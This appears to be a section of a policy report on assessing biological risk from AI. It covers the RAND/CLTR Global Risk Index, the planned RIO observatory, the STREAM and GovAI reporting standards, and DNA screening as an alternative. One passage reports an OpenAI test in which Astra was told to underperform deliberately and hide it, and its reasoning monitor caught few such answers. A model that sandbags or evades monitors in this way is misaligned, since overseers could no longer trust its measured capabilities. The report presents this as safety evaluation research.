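Rather than wait for the British government to run the review, CLTR worked with RAND Europe to produce the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools, which RAND announced in November 2025 as the first of its kind. Two of the four people who had made CLTR's case for the method, Richard Moulange and Cassidy Nelson, were on the team, so the team had reason to hope that the method would work. In the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026), one of the RAND researchers, says the aims were to survey the most advanced tools and to develop a structured way of assessing them that others could repeat. The method has six steps.

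**Define the categories.** The researchers divided biological tools into eight:

- viral vector design (viral vectors are viruses that scientists adapt to carry genes into cells, for instance in gene therapy);
- protein engineering;
- small biomolecule design;
- genetic modification and genome design;
- pathogen property prediction;
- immune system modelling and vaccine design;
- host–pathogen interaction prediction;
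- experimental design, simulation and automation.

All eight are ordinary branches of medical and biological research. The researchers use the categories to decide where to search, which makes them less likely to overlook a whole branch. But Zakaria acknowledges in general terms that fixed categories can miss risks at their boundaries, and that the boundary between biological tools and general-purpose AI is blurring. A recurring index would have to revise its categories from time to time and re-sort the older tools whenever it did. Otherwise, a rise in one category might reflect only a new definition.

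A search of the scientific literature found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. About one in five came from outside the literature search, which is a good reason to keep asking experts in every round, even when a computer does most of the searching.

Published accounts differ slightly on the total number of tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review that cites CLTR's report, gives 1,107. RAND's announcement gives "more than 1,100", which fits either total. None of the three accounts explains the gap of 24. The totals may come from different stages of removing duplicates or unsuitable entries, though that is a guess. Both detailed accounts agree on 76 countries and on 57 tools in the final assessment, so the difference of about 2% does not affect the scores.

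The researchers identified 367 of the 1,131 tools as possibly at the frontier of their field. They then chose a "minimal set" of 57 from the 367 for detailed assessment, to cover a range of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

The researchers chose the 57 tools because they were advanced and varied, not at random, so the share of them that raises concern is not an estimate of the share among biological tools in general. The scores also do not cover every advanced tool, because 310 of the 367 shortlisted tools were not scored.

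The researchers recorded each tool's release date and where its developers were, mapped it to the steps towards a biological weapon that it might help with, and considered its potential for change. The 57 finalist tools came from 24 countries, which supports the claim that developers are scattered. Most of the finalists had appeared in the eighteen months before the research. In the wider group, according to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. A one-off review of this field will soon describe tools that newer ones have overtaken.

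For each tool, assessors judged the capabilities that someone could misuse and, separately, the tool's maturity and availability. Maturity is how well developed the technology is. A program that other laboratories use every week is more mature than one that worked once for its developer. Availability is who can get access to the tool. Some developers let anyone download everything, some run the tool on their own website, and some only describe it in a paper.

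The last step combines these judgements into a single rating for each tool. Thirteen of the 57 tools were rated red, meaning that reducing their risk is a high priority, and 15 were rated amber, meaning that someone should review them case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

RAND's announcement does not give the formula for its ratings, but the published totals allow some inferences. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools, or 47, had at least one open-source component. Only 13 tools were rated red, so being openly available was not enough to earn that rating. They also report that 61.5% of the red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open-source, which means the other five were rated red without being fully open. The rating therefore depends less on availability than a reader might assume, and must depend a good deal on what the tool can do.

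The same review reports no correlation between a tool's availability and its capabilities relevant to misuse. Among the tools reviewed, developers released the more worrying ones about as freely as the others. If developers had been voluntarily cautious, the most capable tools would have been harder to obtain.

### An invented tool, scored twice

A harmless example shows how the six steps fit together. Suppose the aim is to stop a saboteur from creating a strain of yeast that makes dough collapse and spreading it from bakery to bakery. A university laboratory in Belgium has built DoughFold, a program that redesigns yeast enzymes so that bread rises better. The whole example, including the scoring below, is invented.

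The assessors put DoughFold in their protein engineering category because it proposes new enzymes. Their literature search turns up the laboratory's paper, and a baking scientist they consult mentions the same program, so they merge the two entries. They shortlist DoughFold because, according to the paper, seven of ten enzymes it designed worked in a test tube, compared with four of ten for the best earlier program. Two other laboratories have built near copies, but the assessors keep only DoughFold because three similar programs would take places that different kinds of tool could fill.

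The landscape survey records that DoughFold was released in Belgium in March. It could help a saboteur design a yeast, but not grow it by the tonne or get it into bakeries. The laboratory that developed it has announced a second version.

The assessors then score what the program could do if misused, on a scale from 0 to 3. The paper covers only enzymes that help dough rise, and nobody has reported using DoughFold for the opposite purpose. The assessors reason that a program that can identify changes that strengthen dough can probably also identify changes that weaken it. Literature-based assessment often depends on such inferences, because scientists mostly publish the good uses of their work. The inference is plausible. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which researchers changed a drug discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours had a list of candidate toxic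 molecules. Still, DoughFold's enzymes have worked only in test tubes, not in dough, so the assessors give it a 2.

They also score the program's reach from 0 to 3, based on its maturity and availability. DoughFold gets a 1 because nobody else has reproduced the results and users have to send requests to the laboratory, where a researcher reads each one before running the program.

The assessors combine the capability and reach scores using rules agreed in advance. A tool with a capability of 0 or 1 needs no action, however easy it is to obtain. A tool with a capability of 2 is rated amber, or red if its reach is 3. A tool with a capability of 3 is amber if nobody outside can use it and red otherwise. Adding the scores would give a useless program that anyone could download the same total as a highly dangerous one that its makers kept locked away. Multiplying them would give both programs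 0, even though a thief or a disgruntled employee could release the dangerous one at any time. DoughFold, with a capability of 2 and a reach of 1, is amber, so someone contacts the laboratory and asks it to keep reading the requests.

A year later, the laboratory can no longer afford to run the service, so it posts the code and the trained model online with a tutorial. A group in Canada reports the same seven successes out of ten. The assessors leave DoughFold's capability at 2 but raise its reach to 3, which moves the program to red.

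The program's abilities have not changed. Testers who ran it each year would have counted seven working enzymes out of ten both times, and a report containing only this count would have made the risk look unchanged. The assessors noticed the change by reading an announcement.

But they noticed it after the release, when nobody could withdraw the program. Yeast suppliers can still use the red rating to learn what to look out for, and the laboratory's funder now has a reason to ask how the laboratory will release the second version. An assessment has to come before a release to influence it, and RAND recommends that people assess tools for misuse before developing and deploying them.

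The second round would also be easy to get wrong. If the assessors had changed their rules since the first round, they would need to score DoughFold under both versions to know whether a new red rating came from a change in the program or in the rules. If five better programs had appeared during the year, DoughFold might no longer count as frontier and could drop out of the assessment, even though the saboteur could still use it just as effectively. A recurring index should therefore keep tools previously rated red or amber on its list until there is a reason to remove them.

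### Acting on the ratings

A red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely. It does not show that anyone has misused the tool or could carry out an attack with it. Zakaria, who helped build the Index, the best-known one based on published literature, describes it as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment and recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority ones. CLTR proposed the same order of work in 2024, with a literature review first and direct tests of selected tools second.

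Restricting every red tool would also do harm. RAND says several of them can, for example, predict mutations that might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine designers want the same predictions so they can prepare for the next variant. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments. Until that analysis is done, a government that banned every red tool would be acting on an assessment of the risks without one of the benefits.

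Governments also have few safeguards to rely on. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post that summarises the second International AI Safety Report, reports that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological tools had safeguards. Most biological tools pose little danger and may need none, so the share of red tools with safeguards would be more useful to know. Existing safeguards may not last either, because many of these tools are open-source, and Halstead notes that users can generally remove safeguards from open models easily and cheaply.

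Safeguards can fail even when a developer builds them in from the start. The developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which other researchers trained the model further on such viruses and gave it a modest ability of the kind the developers had tried to withhold. An assessor working from published evidence can take account of that result without running the model, and such assessments often rely on tests that others have run and published.

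According to Manlangit and colleagues, the Index does not name the 57 finalists, so the public does not know which tools are red. They interpret this as a deliberate precaution against misuse. It is a compromise between open publication and Halstead's advice to share nothing, because readers still learn how many tools raise concern and in which categories.

The precaution makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check or use. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to find out which American and British rules apply to protein engineering tools, the category where the Index had flagged the most need for immediate action. They had to assemble their own list of models from another source, and they acknowledge that this list is only a proxy for the Index's. A biologist who suspects that the assessors have misrated a tool cannot argue the point in public, because nobody outside knows how it was rated.

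RAND and CLTR could ease this problem, without naming any tools, by having two teams score the same 57 tools separately and publishing how often the teams agreed. Agreement on 54 tools would give readers some reason to trust the scoring, while agreement on only 35 would mean that the colours depend heavily on who does the rating. Even a high rate of agreement would not prove the ratings correct, since both teams could share the same mistaken belief about what is dangerous.

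### Turning the Index into a continuous monitor

The Index describes the field at one moment, and RAND itself calls existing assessments of this kind "mostly static and descriptive". *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* sets out RAND's response, a project meant to find and assess new tools as they appear, using the Index's approach.

In RAND's plan, software will search the web for new biological tools in near real time. A language model adapted to the subject will use the technical descriptions to make an initial risk assessment and select which tools experts will review first. After their review, the Observatory will then report on the tools, research fields and regions that need closer attention. If the plan works, a government could learn of a worrying release within days or weeks instead of waiting for the next report.

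The language model would save the experts a great deal of reading, but nobody may notice when it misses a dangerous tool. If it flags a harmless one, an expert loses an hour but discovers the mistake. RAND could estimate how often the model misses dangerous tools by having experts read a random sample of the tools it set aside. If the model set aside 1,000 tools and the experts found nothing of concern in a sample of 100, they could be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the 1,000 were dangerous. That still allows for up to 30 missed tools, so they might want to read more than 100.

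A second problem is that the model would judge a tool by what its developers wrote. If the danger is not apparent from their description, the model will miss it just as a human reader would, even though it reads faster.

RAND plans two levels of access, with summaries and charts on a public website and detailed assessments for trusted government users. This continues the compromise in the Index. The detailed assessments will give officials the names they would need to contact a developer, which the published totals omit. But RAND will have to choose which governments to trust. The 1,131 tools come from 76 countries, and officials in a country without access would know little more than the public about a red tool built there.

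The Observatory is also meant to help developers directly. They will be able to enter a tool's characteristics and their release plans into a "RIO calculator", which will estimate the risk and point them to voluntary safeguards. A small academic laboratory with no biosecurity expert could use it before deciding whether to post its code. In the bread example, the Belgian laboratory might have learned that posting everything would turn DoughFold red, and released the tutorial and the code without the trained model.

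RAND states that the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate. This warning is necessary because developers will enter the information themselves and could understate a tool's capabilities to get a low score. Keeping the scores coarse would also improve security, because a malicious user could enter the details of several published tools and use precise scores to choose which to download.

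These features are mostly plans. On its project page, RAND writes that it "is developing" the Observatory, that the automated searches will come "eventually", and that it will build the calculator. Zakaria also used the future tense in January 2026. The finished 2025 Index shows that a team can carry out one round of literature-based assessment on a large scale, but not yet that anyone can keep the assessment going year after year, as CLTR and Halstead asked.

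RAND has meanwhile worked on the question of who could use an AI tool's help, which a rating for each tool does not answer. In February 2026 it published a risk-scoring tool for AI-enabled biological design. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, a site that tracks think-tank reports, the scoring tool covers five functions of viruses and scores threats on two scales, the severity of a biological change and the technical ability a person would need to make it. The second scale includes how far advancing AI helps people with less skill.

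The second scale records the skill needed to use a tool, which can change while the tool's capability and availability stay the same. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose model that can plan and reason. A program that only a specialist could operate last year may become usable by a biology student once a chatbot can install it, run it and explain the output. An assessor can then lower the recorded skill requirement, even though nobody has altered the program.

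ThinkTankWeekly reports that RAND proposes the scoring system as a basis for regulatory red lines and for conditions on federal funding. Scores used for these purposes would have to meet a higher standard than those in the Index. If assessors wrongly rate a tool red in a survey, an expert does an unnecessary review, but if they wrongly place it over a legal red line, a laboratory could lose its grant or have to withdraw a useful tool. The laboratory would be entitled to see the evidence and contest the score, so an agency using the scores this way would need an appeals procedure and a way to show the laboratory the reasoning without publishing it.

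## The case for testing by developers under shared standards

Monitoring based on published evidence does not cover unreleased general-purpose models, and the people who know those models best work for the companies that train them. A third group would therefore leave most testing to the developers, require them to report their tests in a common format, and have outsiders check the reports instead of testing every model.

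Many developers also accept outside testing, so the disagreement is over who should do most of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes external testing in its evidence on biology, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to host embedded evaluators.

### What developers can do that outsiders cannot

A developer can test a model while training it and whenever it changes. Early testing matters because a company's own staff use new models before the public does. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach its Critical level for hacking, it tightened the safeguards on internal use and paused work that did not comply with them. It could act immediately because it controlled the computers. A company that found a dangerous biological ability could cut off access to the model just as quickly.

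Developers also have access to every version of the model and decide how long to test it. The UK AI Security Institute had limited time to study whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning, and it could not complete the part of the study in which the model acts on its own.

Secrecy is another argument for testing in-house. Testing a model that lacks safeguards can produce answers that nobody should circulate, and each outside laboratory that holds the model or the transcripts adds another place where they could leak.

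Even full access does not guarantee a correct result. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so deliberately. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. An outsider who could not see the reasoning would have even less evidence.

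The main objection is the developer's stake in the result, and shared standards are meant to make any self-serving choices visible.

### A common vocabulary for tests

The Frontier Model Forum has supplied a vocabulary. Its taxonomy sorts biological tests by method (benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies) and by what they measure:

- general scientific knowledge;
- scientific reasoning, such as interpreting a graph or reviewing a literature;
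- hazardous knowledge needed at a particular step towards a biological weapon;
- the ability to carry out such steps without a person.

The taxonomy makes gaps easier to see. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra could meaningfully help novices, and all four are benchmarks of laboratory troubleshooting and hands-on know-how. None is a controlled study of people, and OpenAI points to earlier laboratory trials for that evidence. The taxonomy classifies tests without ranking them, so readers cannot use it to judge whether those trials are good enough. It also covers only language models.

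Developers already agree on much of what they are looking for. In a separate brief, the Forum notes that their published biological thresholds for help to novices mostly differ only slightly. This similarity makes a common reporting standard more practical.

### STREAM, applied to one system card

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed reporting standard, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Outside testers from METR and SecureBio helped write it. STREAM sets out what anyone who publishes a test result should report alongside it, whereas AEF-1 covers how evaluators stay independent.

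The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting the complete requirement. For a human comparison group, for example, the report must state the number of people and their qualifications to meet the minimum, and must also explain how the evaluators recruited them to earn the full point. Only information in the report counts, so a company gets no credit for details in someone else's paper. A company can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report.

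For example, the first biological test in the Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, consists of virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. Eight of the 28 criteria do not apply to this test, because six concern the grading of written answers and two are for tests without a human comparison. The table compares the other 20 with OpenAI's written account.

| STREAM asks for | OpenAI's account gives | Still missing |
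|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | |
| Capability and threat model | Troubleshooting help for novices making known severe threats | The test's limits as a stand-in for real laboratory work |
| Scores that would show the ability is present or absent | A threshold of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores | Whether OpenAI set it before the test |
| Example question and answer | A general description of the questions | An example |
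| **Construction and scoring** | | |
| Number of questions | 322 | Nothing |
| Format and scoring | Four to ten statements per question, with credit only for picking all the true ones and no others | Nothing |
| Answer key and quality control | Virologists wrote and peer-reviewed the questions | How they settled disputed answers |
| **Running the model** | | |
| Model version | The name Astra | Whether it was identical to the released version |
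| Safeguards during the test | Scores with refusals counted as failures and as successes | Any attempts to get past the refusals |
| Methods for drawing out the model's best | "A variety", including prompting and added software | The prompts, tools and limits for this test |
| **Model's performance** | | |
| Summary score | 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as successes | Whether this is an average or a best run |
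| Uncertainty and number of runs | Nothing | Both |
| Results under other conditions | Nothing | Such results, or a reason for their absence |
| **Human comparison** | | |
| Who took the test | 36 virology experts | How SecureBio recruited them |
| Their scores | An average of 22.1%, and 30.8% at the 78th percentile | A margin of error |
| How they took it | Nothing | Their time limit and resources |
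| **Interpretation** | | |
| Conclusion and its basis | High capability as a precaution, because three of four tests exceeded their thresholds | Nothing |
| What would change the conclusion | Further laboratory trials might | Which results would do so |
| Forecast for the near future | Nothing in its summary | A forecast |
| Time to interpret results before release | Nothing in its summary | The number of days |
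| Disagreements over the results | Nothing in its summary | Whether there were any |

The account describes well how SecureBio built the test, but it omits basic details of how OpenAI ran it, such as whether Astra could search the web and how many attempts it had. These gaps hardly affect the conclusion for this test, because Astra scored far above the threshold and OpenAI had already chosen the more cautious rating.

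They matter more when a score is close to the threshold. Astra missed the threshold on only one of the four tests, a set of 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. It scored 45% even with refusals counted as successes, against a threshold of 54%. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error could be as wide as nine points either way, which would just reach the threshold.

On another test, which had 60 questions, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. It scored 90% if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as successes. Whether Astra reached the threshold therefore depends on how OpenAI counts 16 questions, and readers know this only because OpenAI published both figures.

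Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, used it to compare companies in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They graded three reports from spring 2025 and invited the companies to dispute the grades. On its best-documented test, OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 reached 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 5 of 19. None of the three printed an example question, fully described how the company drew out the model's best performance, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

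In one case from the same comparison, a detail of the method hid real progress. OpenAI gave o3 an easier form of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder form, in which a model must find every true statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI released the o3 report before SecureBio had published its recommended method, and has since adopted the harder form for Astra.

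Checking a report this way takes a few analysts and no access to the model, so outsiders could do it for every major release. But STREAM assesses how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could get full marks for a useless benchmark by describing it properly, and McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also does not yet cover red-teaming or uplift studies.

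According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the publicly described benchmarks in recent model reports have all rapidly become too easy, and outsiders know very little about the quality of most other tests. Better reporting would help outsiders judge those tests, but it would not make the easy benchmarks harder. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests in its novice assessment because they have become too easy.

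A reader also has to trust that the company ran the tests as it says it did. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions data from its diesel cars. Outside evaluators could deter such manipulation by repeating a few of a developer's tests, chosen at random. They would need access to the model, but for far less time than a full assessment takes.

### A standard for safeguards

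STREAM deals mainly with what a model can do. A developer that finds a dangerous ability usually releases the model anyway, behind safeguards, so readers also need to know how well those work. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* argues that there is no agreed way to judge this or to compare one company's safeguards with another's. It makes seven recommendations to developers:

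1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, and how often they block harmless requests.
2. Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs once they have.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how they will tighten as the model gives more biological help, even within one capability tier.
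5. Report how the company reassesses them after new findings.
6. Give vetted researchers a route to the more capable versions.
7. Add other oversight wherever that route relaxes restrictions.

The Astra card shows the need for the first two. OpenAI reports how often Astra refuses hostile prompts about biology, but OpenAI's own attack models helped write the prompts, and the test leaves out the filters that protect the public product. Neither that result nor Anthropic's assurance about Fable's newest filters shows which company's product is harder to misuse.

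Companies also protect their models in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards by function. One group changes the model or its training, such as by filtering the data, to keep it from acquiring dangerous knowledge. The Forum does not say which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. A common standard would therefore work better if it measured how much harmful help users can still get from a model, rather than prescribing a list of safeguards.

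GovAI's third recommendation would have been useful at Anthropic, whose filters did not cover contractors for a time. Anthropic uses vetted access for Mythos, and OpenAI already uses it too. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI offers this model for biological research only to trusted organisations with strong security and governance.

GovAI says its recommendations are not a complete plan, because current tests focus on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results from all these layers into one judgement for each kind of attacker. A single level would be convenient for a regulator, but a strong result in one layer could obscure a weak result in another. For example, excellent refusals would not make up for a vetting process that accepts forged credentials. Developers should therefore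 publish the results for each layer as well.

### How the companies' own rules score

Better reports help outsiders hold a company to its promises only if the promises are clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement with each company's score on each criterion.

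Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor has already adopted in writing.

Risk modelling, which means working out how a hazard could lead to harm, is part of risk identification, where the median score was 16%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, an outsider can check whether a company responded to a test result but not whether the response was sufficient.

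The twelve policies scored poorly on independent review. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would at least be separate from the people making the decisions. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

These scores are strict for a young industry, and they measure written commitments. A company may test more carefully than its policy requires. The low scores are still a serious problem for this approach, because outsiders who rely on reports need firm commitments to compare them with. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development.

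California's SB 53 may encourage this vagueness. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, which gives companies a reason to word their commitments loosely. A law that also set minimum contents for the frameworks would reduce that incentive. The scores describe policies from 2025, at least one of which has changed. Anthropic has since revised its threshold for novel weapons.

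### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement with President Trump. It asks each company for four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
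- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the work.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's first commitment, which is to monitor models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". But none of the four commitments specifies a biological test or a level of capability at which a company must act.

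The auditor is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore confirm that a biology filter was running properly without finding out what the model can do when someone gets past it. The quoted text sends the auditors' reports to the board committee but does not require the company to publish them. CNBC, however, described the reporting line as unspecified.

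Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord names no common auditor or testing method, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to adopt STREAM and GovAI's recommendations, which would give their auditors specific criteria to check. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, it sets no penalty for a signatory that skips the audit it promised.

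## The case for putting other biosecurity measures first

Supporters of independent testing, literature-based monitoring and standard reports by developers disagree about who should assess AI systems, but they all want the assessment to continue for years. A fourth group would put other biosecurity measures first. Some doubt that the science of assessment is mature enough to support a permanent institution. Others think the same effort would prevent more harm if it targeted later steps toward an attack.

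### Is the science mature enough?

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public evidence that AI makes biological attacks more likely and found it thin. Several worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and might gain from lighter regulation. Others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

Some who would put other biosecurity measures first argue that a claim of added risk from AI needs both a sound threat model and a reliable test of it. They apply this standard to two threat models. In one, a chatbot helps someone find information and plan an attack, and the fair comparison is with a person who has only the internet.

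The review found four studies of this kind of help. Soice and colleagues asked three small groups of students without scientific training to plan an attack using chatbots, and concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND included one in a study of 45 people, and the plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no statistically significant gain among 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not say how many people took part.

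Peppin and colleagues would not have taken even a clear gain in planning as enough to establish a greater risk of attack, because an attacker also needs laboratory skill, equipment and materials. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They knew of no study that measured how better information affects the steps after planning.

In the other threat model, skilled people use a biological tool to design a more harmful agent. The review notes that these tools still fell short on ordinary tasks. For example, AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes had worked less well in drug-design software than shapes measured in a laboratory. The data for training better tools are expensive and often private, so the reviewers expected slower and less predictable progress than in other areas of AI. Creating a new pathogen would also take a well-funded team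 with several kinds of expertise, so the reviewers thought this danger was limited mainly to states and other sophisticated groups.

Some researchers concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk. They advised policymakers to invest in better threat models and experiments instead of requiring tests that lack rigour. An opponent of permanent testing can also argue that if the tests are weak, a permanent body would produce more weak results every year and give them official authority.

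Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from small samples and is now out of date. The models named in the studies, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are several generations old. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds have since done significantly better with AI in controlled trials.

Developers' assessments have changed too. In 2024 OpenAI judged that its o1 models posed "limited risk", partly because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. By September 2026 it was treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1. Both are general-purpose models, so the review's advice to focus on AI built specifically for biology now looks too narrow.

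The criticism that tests cover only part of the path to an attack has held up better. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, said in a RAND interview that end-to-end risk is very hard to test, so researchers rely on "snapshots". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most evaluations examine whether a model can help design and produce a pathogen. A SecureBio researcher told the magazine that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. A model could therefore score the same as its predecessor on today's tests while giving much more help with planning and logistics.

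### What biological tools could not do in 2025

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined biological tools more closely in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The Department of Defense sponsored the study. The committee considered three harmful uses of such tools:

- **Designing toxins and other simple molecules.** Tools could already do this, but the harm would probably stay local.
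- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Tools might predict a few specific features linked to virulence, but they lacked the data to model how those features interact.
- **Designing a virus from scratch.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The committee also found that AI did not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a living agent, though automated laboratories might change that.

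The committee's statement that no tool could design a virus was out of date in less than two years, which is a reason to repeat such reviews. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from October, reports that scientists have shown that trained AI models can design entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. Guerra explains in the same podcast that the worst pandemics came from diseases that killed many of the people they infected, spread quickly and were new to the human immune system. A virus that works in bacteria is not evidence that a tool could design for any of these properties in humans.

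Neither group of experts wanted assessment to stop. Peppin and colleagues wrote that it would be "key to continually assess" new generations of AI, especially those trained on biological data. *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) reports that Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired the National Academies committee, said government agencies should assess the risks continuously. The immaturity of the science is therefore a good reason to spend more on methods and to keep today's benchmarks out of law, but it does little to justify waiting to set up a body that could improve them.

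### Screening DNA and preparing for outbreaks

The case for putting other measures first would hold even if the tests were excellent, because information from a model covers only part of the path to an attack. Each later step gives defenders another chance to intervene, and attackers have sometimes failed at the last step. Transformer describes how the Aum Shinrikyo cult made the nerve agent sarin in 1995 but released it so badly that it killed 14 people instead of hundreds or more.

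Skilled people also rarely want to carry out biological attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This record is less reassuring about AI than about trained biologists, because the fear is that a capable model could give the skill to someone who already has the motive.

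DNA synthesis screening is the most prominent alternative to assessing AI systems. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested DNA sequence with a list of dangerous ones and may also check who the customer is. In 2017, scientists rebuilt horsepox, a virus harmless to humans but related to smallpox, from DNA they had ordered for about $100,000. This shows why it is useful to have checks at the companies that sell DNA.

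Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got help from Claude, an open-weight model without safeguards or a textbook, whereas an evaluator has to start again with every new model. The National Academies call screening an important checkpoint, but only for people who use DNA synthesis companies, so it misses anyone who can make DNA without them.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out a gap in American rules, which improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private DNA company. It calls for customer verification, up-to-date lists of dangerous sequences and mandatory reporting. Legislators could act on this gap without waiting for better evidence about how much AI helps an attacker.

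Detecting outbreaks early and preparing treatments also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so money spent on them would be useful even if the danger from AI turned out to be small. In that case, money spent on testing AI models would mainly have provided reassurance.

Poor organisation may be a bigger obstacle to these measures than a lack of technology. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that the technologies for a strong defence are "now largely available" but do not yet form a layered system. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, also think the necessary measures exist, but that there are no teams to research, prioritise and deploy them.

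### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026 RAND (2026) published a strategy for combining such measures, with Guerra as its lead author. It concerns only events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has caused about seven million confirmed deaths, and it concentrates on preventing an attack. Its nine measures fall into four groups:

- **Access to information and AI tools (three measures).** These include safeguards for open-weight models and managed access, under which only approved users can reach sensitive systems.
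- **Access to materials (one measure).** Suppliers would screen more products and more customers for biological materials that could go into a weapon.
- **Detection of misuse (two measures).** Companies would monitor the use of AI models in real time, and companies, agencies and governments would share warning signs.
- **Deterrence (three measures).** Early warning, attribution (finding out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks would make an attack less attractive.

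The strategy combines so many measures because attackers differ. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the team considered six types of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual to a state whose research is nearly as advanced as America's. Cutting off information or materials may stop the individual, but a state can usually get around such barriers. The defender therefore has to persuade the state that an attack would fail or be traced back to it.

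Sharing warning signs matters because a careful attacker might leave only a small trace at each company. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a report's example of someone who questions several AI models and approaches several suppliers. Each company sees an ambiguous sign, and only a body that receives all the signs can see the pattern.

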